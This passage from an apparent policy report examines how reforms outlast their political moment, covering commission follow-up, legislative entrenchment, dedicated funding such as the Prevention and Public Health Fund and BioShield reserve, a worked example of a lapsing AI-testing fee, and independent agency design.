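Follow-up in Britain is more organized than it was for most earlier inquiries. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) provides a public dashboard, which officials redesigned in November 2026. Bereaved families track progress separately because they don't want to rely on the government's account of itself. In the campaign group's judgement, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) lists 11 of the first 36 recommendations as on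 track, 13 as making moderate progress, six as making little progress and six as rejected. The same page reports that only one in five recommendations from about 30 earlier inquiries into healthcare scandals were ever fully implemented.

The process is also slow. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its seventh report, on testing and contact tracing, in November, nearly seven years after the virus emerged.

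### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created during the first Trump administration, had its cybersecurity proposals ready before the SolarWinds hack. It reported in March 2020 with 82 recommendations and wrote bill text for those that needed a statute. Four of its members were sitting legislators, two from each party, who could take that text to their own committees. Within a year, Congress had enacted about two dozen of the recommendations through the annual defence bill, most visibly a National Cyber Director in the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that putting legislators on a commission may compromise its independence, but in this case the benefits seem to have outweighed that risk.

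The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a non-profit that publishes an annual assessment. In 2024, Ma and Montgomery reported in *Annual Assessments* that about 80 percent of the original recommendations were complete or nearly so. The next assessment was the first to find a decline. The figures in the table come from *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), and the last row is the remainder.

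| Status of the 82 recommendations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 12% | 17% |
| Everything else | 8% | 14% |

The drop in the top row is about ten recommendations. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* puts it at nearly a quarter of those previously implemented. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that the assessment attributed the drop to cuts in budgets, staff and cyber diplomacy.

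Those cuts came under the president who had been in office when Congress created the commission, so they can't be explained simply as one party undoing the other's work. Support from both parties helped get the measures enacted but did little to protect their funding and staff. The scoring did at least make the reversal visible within a year. The scorers want the recommendations adopted, so they aren't neutral. That bias would normally lead them to overstate progress or raise the alarm too readily, but the yearly scores make either tendency easier to spot.

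### Do commissions only work where agreement already exists?

Sceptics say that a commission merely records an agreement that politicians were going to reach anyway, and some good examples support them. In May 2021 the House passed a bill to create a commission on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Its members would have been split evenly between the parties, like the 9/11 Commission's, but NPR's *Senate Republicans Have Blocked Jan. 6 Commission* (2021) reported that the bill failed in the Senate. In 2010, 11 of the 18 members of President Obama's fiscal commission, known as Simpson-Bowles, endorsed a plan to cut the deficit. This was more than expected, but short of the 14 votes needed to send the plan to Congress. Townhall (2014) remarked that both parties praised the plan and then avoided enacting most of it.

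The political scientist Jordan Tama has made the most careful case on the other side. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama (2011) drew on case studies, an original database and more than 200 interviews to argue that commissions are most valuable in a crisis, when policymakers are under pressure to act but can't agree on what to do. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* describes how a commission can then serve as a focal point, because its bipartisan credibility gives politicians one proposal to settle on. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2012) explains that he also expected commissions to have more influence if the executive branch created them or if their mandate was narrow. The 9/11 Commission had neither advantage, so the crisis itself probably accounted for much of its influence.

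A database of commissions contains only those that were created, so it leaves out failed proposals such as the COVID-19 and January 6 commissions. Counting only completed commissions will make commissions in general look better at overcoming disagreement than they are.

The 9/11 case still counts against the strong form of the objection. Before the report, there was wide agreement that intelligence had failed but none on creating a national intelligence director, which powerful House Republicans were still resisting in November 2004. The commission helped turn a shared wish for change into a particular law. It could not do the same for congressional oversight, where the members who would lose power controlled the outcome. The useful test for a reformer is whether leaders of both parties already want change and can let outsiders specify it without losing too much themselves.

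Even a commission that fails this test may be useful later. In January 2001, a national security commission warned of a direct attack on American soil. Tama (2011) writes in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that its report "landed with a thud". The commission had also proposed a homeland security agency, and in 2002 Congress created a similar department. FEMA declined inside that department, so the report's influence doesn't prove that it was right.

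## What one legislature can impose on the next

Even when both parties support a reform, later legislators can undo it. In Britain and the United States, a clause forbidding repeal has almost no legal force, because a later ordinary law can override an earlier one. Reformers therefore have to find other ways to make reversal difficult.

### The rule against binding successors

As Sanders recounts in *State Con Law Case of the Week* (2021), the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." The reason was parliamentary sovereignty. Parliament has no legal superior, but an earlier Parliament that could bind the present one would be its superior. Blackstone also borrowed from Cicero the practical point that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal.

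This reasoning doesn't fully apply in the United States, where Congress is subject to the Constitution. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) explains that American lawyers use the rule to distinguish the Constitution, which takes special majorities to amend, from ordinary law. The Supreme Court applied the rule in Newton v. Commissioners (1879). Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" a county seat at Canfield, where residents gave land and money for the buildings, but later moved it to Youngstown. The Court allowed the move because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

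### Should legislatures be able to bind their successors?

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued for discarding the rule against entrenchment. Entrenchment means making a law harder to change than an ordinary one. They imagined a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later legislature could first repeal the voting requirement by a simple majority, then lift the ban. But the drafters could prevent this by applying the two-thirds requirement to itself as well. So entrenchment is at least logically possible, contrary to Cicero's view.

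They also think entrenchment would be useful. Lenders might charge a government less interest if it needed a supermajority to repudiate its debts, and legislators who expect to give in to local pressure could commit themselves in advance. No clause of the Constitution expressly forbids entrenchment, and everyone accepts that Congress may pass a law that expires on a fixed date, even though such a law also affects what a later Congress has to do.

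The usual objection to entrenchment is that it lets past majorities rule present ones. Posner and Vermeule reply that ordinary laws do this too. If a legislature replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel, it keeps cyclists out for years, because a later majority would have to pay for new concrete. This is a good answer to the claim that legislatures may never burden their successors, but it works less well as a defence of the two-thirds rule. A later majority with 55 percent of the votes could pay for new concrete if it badly wanted bicycles in the park, but it could not lift an entrenched ban on them, however much it was willing to spend.

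Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that this omission makes their case incoherent. He also argues that entrenchment is unfair to later generations and open to abuse by interest groups. Posner and Vermeule had anticipated the point about interest groups, arguing that lobbyists would pay more for an entrenched law but spend less on defending it afterwards. They may be right, but this doesn't establish which effect would be larger. Enforcement is the more serious problem for anyone designing a reform. If no court will strike down a later law that violates an entrenchment clause, the clause works only if later legislators choose to follow it.

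*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) relies on the constitutional clause that lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules. As Doran (2018) describes the argument in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, the clause gives every Congress full authority over how it passes laws, so an earlier Congress can't take that authority away. Doran finds this circular. The clause does not mention time, and it could equally well allow a chamber to adopt rules that bind its successors. Chemerinsky had accepted in an earlier article with another scholar that the clause is silent on timing. Doran also criticizes Posner and Vermeule, who can't point to a clause that permits entrenchment.

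Roberts and Chemerinsky make a stronger argument when they warn that entrenchment would magnify the effects of a temporary radical majority and stop later legislatures from adapting to new conditions. Posner and Vermeule answer that legislatures already have many ways to do lasting damage, and that they will rarely bind themselves without a strong consensus. But a strong consensus is a poor safeguard after a disaster, because it can form before anyone has established the cause, as it did with the PATRIOT Act.

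Doran thinks the debate has little practical importance. He distinguishes hard entrenchment, which strictly binds a later majority, from soft entrenchment, which only makes change more difficult. Hard entrenchment probably doesn't exist in federal law, because each Congress decides for itself whether it has validly passed a bill. Soft entrenchment is common, but its strength depends on whether later legislators choose to respect it. In 2011 Congress capped much of its own spending for a decade, with automatic cuts to enforce the caps, and then relaxed them for every year from 2014 to 2019. A 1990 law on closing surplus military bases proved much more durable. A commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected them within 45 days. Three later Congresses followed the procedure, probably because many members wanted bases closed but did not want to vote to close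 one in their own district.

### Three attempts to bind

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a fifteen-member Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. If officials forecast that costs would grow faster than a set rate, the board would propose savings, and the health secretary would have to carry them out unless Congress passed equivalent ones. Under the act's special procedure for abolishing the board, members of Congress had to introduce a joint resolution by February 1, 2017, and three-fifths of all members of each chamber had to pass it in time for it to become law by August 15.

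Congress missed that deadline but still repealed the board in February 2018, in the same budget law that relaxed the spending caps for 2018 and 2019. The repeal took effect even though the House vote, 240 to 186, was well short of three-fifths of its members. By then the board was effectively defunct and an easy target. No president had ever nominated anyone to it, and Medicare costs had never grown fast enough to trigger the process, so nobody could point to savings it had made.

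Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was closer to the kind of promise that Posner and Vermeule have in mind. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had formed a coalition, and each wanted assurance that the other would not trigger an early election. The Act set elections five years apart. An earlier election required either the votes of two-thirds of all MPs (434 of 650) or a vote of no confidence, if no government then won a confidence vote within fourteen days.

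The coalition lasted its full five years. In the autumn of 2019, Boris Johnson's government tried three times to call an early election but failed to get the two-thirds majority that the 2011 Act required. Its best result was 299 votes. The day after the third defeat, the Commons passed a short bill setting an election for December 12. The bill needed only a simple majority, but it passed by 438 to 20, which would also have met the two-thirds threshold. The lower requirement still mattered, because smaller opposition parties were ready to help the government reach a majority, and Labour could no longer block an election by abstaining. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

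In a third case, the British government stopped meeting a legal target without changing the law. A 2015 Act requires ministers to ensure that the country spends 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid each year. In November 2020 the government announced that it would spend 0.5 percent in 2021, because the pandemic had damaged the public finances. It first planned to change the law, then decided it didn't need to. Under the Act, a minister who misses the target has to explain why to Parliament, and may cite economic or fiscal circumstances. The Act also prevents the courts from enforcing the target.

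In July 2021 the Commons voted 333 to 298 for the lower aid figure. In February 2025 a Labour government announced that aid would fall to 0.3 percent by 2027. The legal duty to spend 0.7 percent remained in force throughout. Aid was cut and the duty went unenforced, which Parliament had made easy by giving nobody outside Parliament a way to enforce the target.

### Making reversal costly

Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can make a policy hard to repeal without changing the rules for repeal, which they call functional entrenchment. Politicians can strengthen the policy's supporters or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body that opponents will find harder to influence. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted Social Security pensions defended so well that "no damn politician" could ever scrap them. Setting up trust funds and protecting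 agency heads from dismissal can serve a similar purpose.

A policy may survive because a majority still wants it, not because it is entrenched, as Levinson and Sachs acknowledge of Social Security. The methods that entrench a policy can also serve narrow partisan ends. In 2011 Wisconsin Republicans sharply restricted the public-sector unions that supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs doubt there is a good reason to condemn unrepealable statutes while overlooking laws like this one. A disaster reform is easier to justify if it lasts by giving people a reason to defend it than if it lasts by disabling its critics.

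#### Contracts

The Supreme Court's 1996 decision in United States v. Winstar shows how a contract can make a change in the law expensive without forbidding it.

1. Interest rates rose sharply around 1980, and hundreds of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly finance home mortgages, became insolvent. The federal insurance fund could not afford to pay off all their depositors.
2. Regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones, whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, they let the buyers count the shortfall, under the name of "supervisory goodwill", as part of the capital that every thrift had to hold. In the three deals before the Court, buyers could write it off over 25 to 40 years.
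3. In 1989 Congress tightened the rules and largely stopped thrifts from counting this goodwill. The three buyers suddenly had too little capital. Regulators seized two of them, and the third survived by raising private money.
4. The three sued for breach of contract. The government replied that its regulators could not have contracted away Congress's power to change the law.
5. The Court ruled for the thrifts by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter's lead opinion read the agreements as promises to cover the buyers' losses if the rules changed. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had to pay damages.

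This respects the rule against binding successors because the 1989 law stayed in force. As Levinson and Sachs point out, if damages are the only remedy, the only barrier to change is the political difficulty of paying them. A contract protects mainly against financial loss and makes repeal more expensive, but it can't keep the work going. A government that no longer wants a vaccine factory can pay the owner and let it close. Most federal purchasing contracts also let the government terminate for its own convenience, which limits what the contractor can recover, so that clause is worth checking before relying on a contract.

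Contracts can also protect old policies against reform. In Winstar, older contracts made the 1989 law, the reform that followed the crisis, more expensive. In *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, Serkin warns that local governments are getting better at using contracts and property transfers to bind their successors, which threatens to shift democratic power from later voters to earlier ones.

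#### Organized beneficiaries

Before Social Security, older Americans were not especially powerful or active in politics. Levinson and Sachs describe how the programme gave them a reason to organize and some of the means. Such beneficiaries can guard a programme against repeal, lapse and loss of funding, because they notice when a payment is at risk.

Beneficiaries are better at protecting their payments than the agency that makes them. In 2025 the Social Security Administration announced plans to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000 while pensions continued. Since prevention has few visible beneficiaries, its most likely defenders are those who receive money or services between catastrophes, such as local health departments or laboratories with regular grants. Drafters therefore have a reason to spread some of the work around the country, even if one central office would be simpler.

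#### Private investment

A company that has spent money to comply with a rule may not want Congress to repeal it, since rivals that delayed would then gain an advantage. This can guard against repeal, and to some extent against non-enforcement, because a company that complies has reason to report competitors that don't, but it does little to protect the regulator's budget. Levinson and Sachs suggest that supporters of climate policy could create tradable emissions permits, so that the businesses involved would want to keep the scheme.

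Investors do not automatically gain a legal claim when a reform is repealed. When Congress created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, it specified in the statute that they were not property rights. Holders could lobby to keep the scheme, but they had a much weaker case for compensation than the thrifts in Winstar. To help a reform last, the investment also needs to be large and hard to reverse. A company that has built new equipment to meet a standard has more to lose from repeal than one that has written a safety policy.

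#### Procedural rules

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Doran adds that committees and party leaders in both chambers can also stop a bill. These obstacles protect a permanent law against repeal, but they make temporary laws more likely to lapse and programs more likely to lose funding, because supporters have to overcome them for every renewal or yearly appropriation.

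The protection is also less secure than it looks. Certain budget bills are exempt from the filibuster. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities changed how the Senate ended debate on nominations, even though its written rules required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change.

A more modest device is to require that any repeal be explicit. Under the National Emergencies Act, a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it overrides it. Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment. Congress can still repeal the Act by a simple majority, but it has to do so openly. Such a requirement is easy to include in a preparedness law, and it helps prevent someone from weakening the law through a little-noticed clause in a large spending bill.

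#### Parallel state laws

If several states adopt the same duty, a federal repeal removes only the federal version. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission voted to abandon its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. California passed its own version the next year, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022. The Oil Pollution Act had similarly left state laws in place.

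State laws can guard against the repeal, lapse or non-enforcement of federal laws, since state attorneys general can bring their own cases. States can't easily replace federal money or specialist staff, and a small state may have few people able to investigate a technically difficult case. Congress can also preempt state laws, and state AI laws face that risk.

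## Securing the money

A reform can remain law and still run out of money. Types of funding differ mainly in how often Congress has to vote for them and in what an opponent has to do to stop them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, at least on paper.

| Type of funding | How it works | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress votes a sum for one year at a time | Either chamber, by failing to agree on the next sum |
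| Multi-year advance appropriation | Congress votes several years' money at once | A later Congress, by passing a law to take back what remains. When the term ends, nobody has to act |
| Mandatory funding | A standing law provides money every year | A later Congress, by amending that law |
| Trust fund with its own tax or fee | A charge on a particular activity goes into a reserved account | A later Congress, by amending the law, or by doing nothing if the charge has an expiry date |
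| Money held outside the budget | The government hands a sum to a separate holder, such as a trust or an international bank | Whoever controls the holder |

The ranking is based on how much easier it is to block a law in Congress than to pass one. It does not predict how much money a programme will get. Even after Congress provides money, officials can withhold it, which is called impoundment, or cancel the grants it funds, as the Trump administration did with public health grants in 2025 and 2026.

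### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

Public health advocates tried to avoid the yearly vote on funding through the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act created a Prevention and Public Health Fund with a permanent appropriation for work such as immunization, health screening and prevention research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), a Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over ten years, but the final law provided $15 billion. The yearly sum was to start at $500 million, reach $2 billion in 2015 and stay there. Most of the money has gone to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

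The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, by US fiscal year, which begins the previous October.

| Year | Promised in 2010 | Left after later laws | Reached agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2011 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 949 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 928 |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 927 |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 932 |
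| 2017 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 931 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 900 | 841 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 900 | 844 |
| 2020 | 2,000 | 950 | 894 |
| 2021 | 2,000 | 950 | 896 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| Total | 23,000 | 12,950 | 12,278 |

Congress amended the sums five times, and the fund lost money in other ways too:

- 2012: Congress cut $6.25 billion from the years 2013 to 2021.
- 2013: The health department spent $454 million, almost half of that year's money, on enrolling people in health insurance. It argued that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Automatic across-the-board budget cuts, known as sequestration, also began to reduce the fund and took $671 million by 2023.
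- 2016: Congress cut another $3.5 billion from the years 2018 to 2024.
- December 2017: Congress cut $750 million from the years 2019 to 2022. Yeager, in *Cuts to Prevention and Public Health Fund Puts CDC Programs at Risk*, reported that the money went to children's health insurance.
- February 2018: The budget law that repealed the Medicare payment board added $400 million to the years 2019 to 2021 but took at least $1.55 billion from later ones.
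- December 2022: Congress cut at least $1.1 billion from the years 2026 to 2029.

From 2010 to 2023, agencies received $12.3 billion of the $23 billion that the original law promised. The fund lost $10.7 billion, or 47 percent. If the money spent on insurance enrolment also counts as a loss, the share rises to 49 percent.

The fund's permanence helped make it a target. Official forecasts count a standing appropriation as future spending, so a bill's sponsors can cut it and use the saving to pay for something else. Most of the five laws made their cuts in sections labelled as offsets or savings. The cuts also fell mostly on future years, for which no clinic or laboratory yet had a grant to lose.

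Even the money that arrived may have added little to public health funding. The fund provided between 7 and 13 percent of the CDC's core budget each year from 2011 to 2023, yet after inflation that budget never rose above its 2010 level. Congress may have used the fund to replace other money, though the CDC's budget might have fallen further without it. The evidence of replacement is stronger for 2026, when the CDC's share of the fund rose by $212 million and its main yearly appropriation fell by $232 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

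The original law was meant to prevent this. The U.S. Code still requires transfers to increase funding "over the fiscal year 2008 level". But inflation makes a baseline fixed in dollars easier to meet every year. A better clause would set a floor for the yearly appropriation that rises with prices. Congress could still waive the floor, but it would have to do so openly.

In 2026 the fund had $1.525 billion before sequestration, about three quarters of the amount originally promised. President Trump's budget for 2027 proposed to abolish it. The CDC budget table shows that yearly appropriations would replace the fund's $596 million for immunization, while some other programmes would end. One of these was a $160 million block grant for state health departments, which a House committee also voted to end in June. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign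 Operations* (2026) reported that the Senate's appropriations committee released its own health spending bill in November. If Congress leaves the statute alone, the fund will reach $2 billion a year in 2030, fifteen years later than originally promised.

### Project BioShield's ten-year reserve

After the attacks of 2001, the US government wanted medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons. Companies saw little reason to develop them, because they would have no significant commercial market. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the health department could agree to buy a product up to ten years before delivery. At first it paid companies only on delivery. A 2006 law then let it pay up to half the contract's value as the company reached agreed milestones.

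A promise of this kind needs money that will still be there a decade later. Congress had already approved $5.593 billion in a separate spending law. The law made $3.418 billion available through 2008 and the rest from 2009 to 2013, with a limit of $890 million in the first year (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* shows that later Congresses took back or transferred $2.291 billion of the reserve, or 41 percent. The prevention fund lost a similar share, but most of the money taken from BioShield stayed in the same field. Congress moved $1.825 billion to the advanced development of countermeasures, $304 million to basic research and $137 million to pandemic influenza. It cancelled only $25 million.

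Some of these transfers were probably sensible. The reserve was designed to buy products well on the way to completion, and some companies needed more help at an earlier stage. The department cancelled its first contract, an $879 million order for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, after the company missed a milestone. It used the remaining money to award contracts for twelve countermeasures.

Funding dropped when the reserve expired. Congress had authorized $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but it appropriated only $255 million for 2014. Yearly funding later recovered, reaching $850 million in 2026, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by NACCHO, the association of local health departments. For 2027, the president requested $725 million and the House committee approved $880 million.

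Yearly votes can eventually provide as much cash as a reserve did, but not the same assurance, because a developer starting a ten-year project in 2014 could not know that the budget would recover. One remedy would be for Congress to add a new final year to the reserve every year, while the earlier years are still funded. If Congress missed a vote, the reserve would become a year shorter, but current contracts would continue.

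### Oil taxes that lapsed and returned

A dedicated tax gives a programme its own income. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the federal response to oil spills and compensates people for some of the damage, then tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. Congress created the fund in 1986 and put it to work after the Exxon Valdez disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) shows how irregular its main source of income has been:

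| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995 to 2005 | None |
| 2006 to 2018 | Restored, then raised to 8 cents under a 2008 law and 9 cents in 2017 |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020 to 2025 | 9 cents |

By 2006, after eleven years without the tax, the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million. During the next gap, Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019) reported that the fund was losing millions of dollars in revenue. The tax expired again at the end of 2025. Members of the previous Congress had introduced bills to make it permanent and raise it to 10 cents, but neither became law.

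The Superfund programme cleans up land contaminated with hazardous chemicals when the polluter can't be found or can't do the work. Its taxes on oil and chemicals expired at the end of 1995. The money already collected kept the programme going for several years, and then general taxpayers paid most of the bill. The tax on oil did not return until 2023, according to The Tax Adviser.

This time Congress gave the Superfund oil tax no expiry date. KPMG's *"Oil spill tax" imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) contrasts it with the oil spill tax, which is in the same section of the tax code and applies to the same barrels. The IRS, the federal tax agency, had announced a combined rate of 27 cents a barrel for 2026. Congress let the oil spill tax expire, without having to decide whether Superfund deserved the money more, and the rate fell to the Superfund tax's 18 cents.

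A tax also needs the right base. Since 2011 the IRS has treated crude made from oil sands as exempt from the oil spill tax, because the tax code defines crude oil narrowly. The spill law defines oil more broadly, so the fund may have to pay for spills of a product that contributes nothing to it.

A drafter has to secure the authority to spend the money as well as the fee that raises it. The oil spill fund can spend up to $150 million a year on urgent responses, claims and environmental damage without a new vote, but its other work depends on yearly appropriations, however much money is in the account.

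### Mexico's disaster fund

Mexico went further and held disaster money in a trust at a state development bank, so unspent sums could carry over to the next year. It created its natural disaster fund, FONDEN, in 1996, mainly to rebuild public infrastructure and poor people's housing. The budget law later required the government to set aside at least 0.4 percent of federal spending each year for FONDEN and related funds.

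In October 2020, Mexico's Congress voted to abolish 109 public trusts, including the disaster fund FONDEN. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said the trusts were opaque and corrupt. His government also wanted the money during the pandemic. Disaster relief continued as an ordinary budget item, without the protection of a separate reserve.

FONDEN was outside the yearly budget, but the government could still take its money because the trustee was a state bank and one law could close the trust. Money held by an international body, as the World Bank does for the Pandemic Fund, is harder for a single government to take. That government can still stop contributing, so the arrangement protects money already paid in better than it protects future income.

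### Why mandatory pandemic funding failed

COVID-19 produced several proposals to put American preparedness on a mandatory footing. Senator Patty Murray introduced a bill that would have built up to $4.5 billion a year for the basic work of health departments, such as laboratories and disease tracking. In 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics. The largest request came in March 2022, in the budget for 2023. It asked for $81.7 billion over five years:

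- $40 billion for the health department's emergency preparedness office.
- $28 billion for the CDC.
- $12.1 billion for the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.
- $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and vaccines.

Congress did not enact the request. The next two budgets proposed $20 billion for the same purpose. The Congressional Research Service (2024) calculated that the second of these, which also included mandatory funding for other health programmes, would have raised the CDC's total funding by 49 percent.

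No single vote defeated the $81.7 billion, so any explanation involves some inference. New mandatory spending would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans were already resisting a much smaller emergency request for COVID-19 and wanted an account of earlier unspent money. Democrats could have used a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but they held exactly 50 seats and needed all their senators' votes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia had blocked their main spending bill in December 2021. The smaller version he accepted in July 2022 concentrated on energy, drug prices and taxes.

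Timing probably also mattered. In March 2021, Congress passed the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan by simple majority. That plan and earlier COVID-19 laws provided several years of money for general public health work, such as modernizing data systems, but the funding was one-time. The administration made its largest request a year after this opportunity had passed. In December 2022, Congress enacted most of Murray and Burr's pandemic bill in a spending package that also cut the Prevention and Public Health Fund for 2026 to 2029.

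Another weakness was that the request covered only five years, so it would have worked more like the BioShield reserve than like Social Security. Congress would have had to decide on new money around 2027, when the pandemic was well in the past.

### The case against earmarking

Earmarking means reserving money for one purpose. The oil spill fund is good evidence for critics of earmarking. It grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, when it earned $362 million in interest, more than its recent annual spending. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should pay more tax into a fund that can cover its normal costs from interest.

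The law lets the fund spend only $1.5 billion on any one incident, so the 2024 balance would cover six spills at the limit. One very large spill therefore could not empty the fund, although that is the usual worry. BP and its partners paid roughly $67 billion after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and another company might not be able to. To protect against a catastrophe like that, Congress would have to raise the limit as well as the balance. Otherwise, much of the money will probably go unused.

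Earmarking can also tie money to the wrong threat. BioShield could buy products only against agents that the Department of Homeland Security had formally identified as dangers to national security. In early 2014 the list included anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and plague, but no influenza virus or coronavirus. In 2009, Congress had to transfer money out of BioShield's reserve to help with pandemic influenza. A fund designed around one disaster may be of little use in the next unless its purpose is broad or officials have some power to move money.

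Too much discretion also causes problems, as the spending on insurance enrolment showed. Since 2014 Congress has decided each year which programmes receive the prevention fund's money, while a standing law sets the total. This is a reasonable compromise because legislators can correct poor uses without voting for the whole sum again, though it did not stop them from cutting the total in other bills.

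Healy and Malhotra's findings on voters suggest that prevention is at an unfair disadvantage when programmes compete for public money. This weakens the broader objection to earmarking, which is that every programme should have to compete on its merits. The case for protected funding is therefore strongest for work that has to continue in quiet years, such as keeping specialist staff and replacing expired drugs. Equipment and one-off projects can more easily wait for a yearly vote.

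### A fee that lapses for one year

Suppose that a government charges developers of advanced AI models a fee that raises $100 million a year. The money goes into a fund that spends $80 million a year on testing their models. The fund starts empty and earns 4 percent interest on whatever it holds at the start of each year. It can spend its balance without a new vote. In a normal year:

Closing balance = (1.04 × opening balance) + 100 − 80

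The table shows the closing balance in millions of dollars if the fee continues, and if legislators let it lapse for one year.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Testing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lapse | 20.0 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 84.9 | 108.3 | 0 |
| Lapse in year 3 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 0 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 37.6 |
| Lapse in year 5 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 84.9 | 8.3 | 0 |

If the fee lapses in year 3, the fund has only $42.4 million, including interest, to pay for $80 million of testing, so it has to cancel nearly half the work. The fee returns in year 4, but after five years the fund holds $40.8 million instead of $108.3 million. The balance doesn't show all the damage, because specialists who lost their jobs in year 3 may not come back.

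If the same lapse happens in year 5, the fund can pay for all the planned testing and still have $8.3 million left. It needs about $77 million at the start of a year to cover that year without the fee, and it doesn't reach that level until the end of year 4, so an earlier expiry date would put the testing at risk. If legislators insist on an earlier date, they could put $34 million into the fund when it opens, which would be just enough to cover a lapse in year 3.

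## Choosing the agency and protecting its leadership

Protected funding does little good if the head of the agency refuses to take it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without a yearly vote. In February 2025 President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head, and Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. A drafter therefore also has to decide who will run an agency and who can dismiss that person.

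### The traditional independent agency

Congress has a standard design for agencies that it wants to keep partly independent of the president. The design began with the Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 to regulate railroads. The best-known example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud.

| Feature | Example | What it was meant to prevent |
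|---|---|---|
| Multi-member board | The FTC has five commissioners | A president changing policy by replacing one person |
| Staggered terms | FTC terms last seven years and end at different times | A new president replacing everyone at once, and the loss of experience |
| Party balance | At most three FTC commissioners may come from one party | One party using the agency to reward friends and punish opponents |
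| For-cause removal protection | The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | Threats of dismissal over particular decisions |
| Its own budget | The Federal Reserve pays for itself, outside congressional control | Politicians starving the agency of money |

As a senator, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the nation's waterways. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) quotes him as saying, "Transportation should be no political football." His colleagues feared that policy would otherwise swing with each new administration.

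### Whether insulation helps an agency survive

Agencies, like programmes, have a reputation for lasting forever, which may be exaggerated. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of its 421 agencies had closed, but it looked at the agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed in between.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the government's official manual to list the agencies created from 1946 to 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and research institutions. He found that a change of party was one of the main causes of termination, as Berry and colleagues later found for programmes. For instance, Republicans won Congress in 1994 and abolished the Bureau of Mines the next year.

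Of the 423 agencies in Lewis's 2004 article, 250 (59 percent) had been terminated by the end of 1997. That figure overstates how often the government stopped doing the work, because Lewis counted an agency as terminated if a reorganization destroyed its identity, even if another body took over its functions. When the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies, he recorded four terminations, although the government was expanding its work against drugs.

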